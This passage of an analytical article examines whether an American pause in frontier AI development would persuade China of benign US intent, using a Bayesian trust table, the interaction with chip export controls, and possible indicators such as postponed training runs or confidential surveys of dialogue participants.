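Better information about what Chinese laboratories do would help American officials judge China's appeals. Thorbecke cites figures from Concordia AI, a group that studies AI safety in China. The number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety published each month rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. But only five of the ten leading Chinese developers had reported the results of safety tests alongside any model they released in the past year. These figures suggest growing concern about safety among researchers, but they are little help in judging whether the government would exploit American restraint.

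### Whether chip controls cancel the signal

American export controls make it harder for China to interpret any American restraint. In November the United States tightened its rules on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, as Amodei's essay had recommended. If a pause came with new controls like these, Beijing might have to interpret the two together. The November rule did not undercut a signal of restraint, because no American pause accompanied it.

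Suppose Beijing's trust in Washington is 0.2, and that 70% of benign American governments and 20% of greedy ones would pause. Suppose also that 60% of benign governments and 90% of greedy ones would tighten chip controls.

| What Beijing sees | Benign governments that would do this | Greedy governments that would do this | Beijing's trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause alone | 70% | 20% | 0.47 |
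| A pause and tighter controls, decided separately | 42% | 18% | 0.37 |
| A pause and tighter controls, where the controls lead half of greedy governments to pause | 42% | 45% | 0.19 |

If the decisions to pause and to tighten controls are unrelated, the controls weaken the signal but leave most of its effect. They are probably related, though, because tighter controls make a pause safer. If enough greedy governments paused for that reason, a pause would give Beijing no reason to trust Washington more than before.

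Controls might also persuade more benign governments to pause. If every benign government paused once it had tighter controls, Beijing's trust would be 0.25 in the last row instead of 0.19, still only a small gain over the original 0.2.

Controls already in place when a pause began would do less harm, because Beijing would have taken them into account. To make its pause reassure China, a government could promise not to add controls during it, or offer to relax some if China paused too. A greedy government would find the offer to relax controls harder to make, because it would have to give up some of its means of staying ahead.

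### How to tell whether a pause has changed a rival's mind

Praise or criticism from Beijing would be weak evidence of whether an American pause had worked. It would be stronger evidence of success if China did something that would be dangerous if the United States still sought to dominate it. For example, China might postpone a large training run that it had the chips to carry out, or let foreign inspectors see a data centre used by its armed forces.

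Even then, American officials would have to rule out a shortage of chips or fear of AI as the reason. To guard against wishful thinking, they could write down before the pause what they would expect an unconvinced China to do, then compare this with what happened.

Researchers could also measure beliefs more directly, as Yoder and Haynes did. Chinese and Western groups have held about a dozen unofficial dialogues on AI since 2023, according to Thorbecke. Organisers could ask the Chinese participants in confidence, before and after a pause, how likely the United States would be to exploit Chinese restraint. The answers of those most suspicious beforehand would be especially informative. But people who attend such meetings are probably more open to cooperation than the officials who decide China's policy.

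Washington could badly misread China if it looked only at China's behaviour. China might race on during an American pause because it doubted that the United States was peaceful, or because it was fully convinced of this and saw a chance to get ahead. A larger or clearer American step might help in the first case, but in the second it would only give China more time to exploit the pause.
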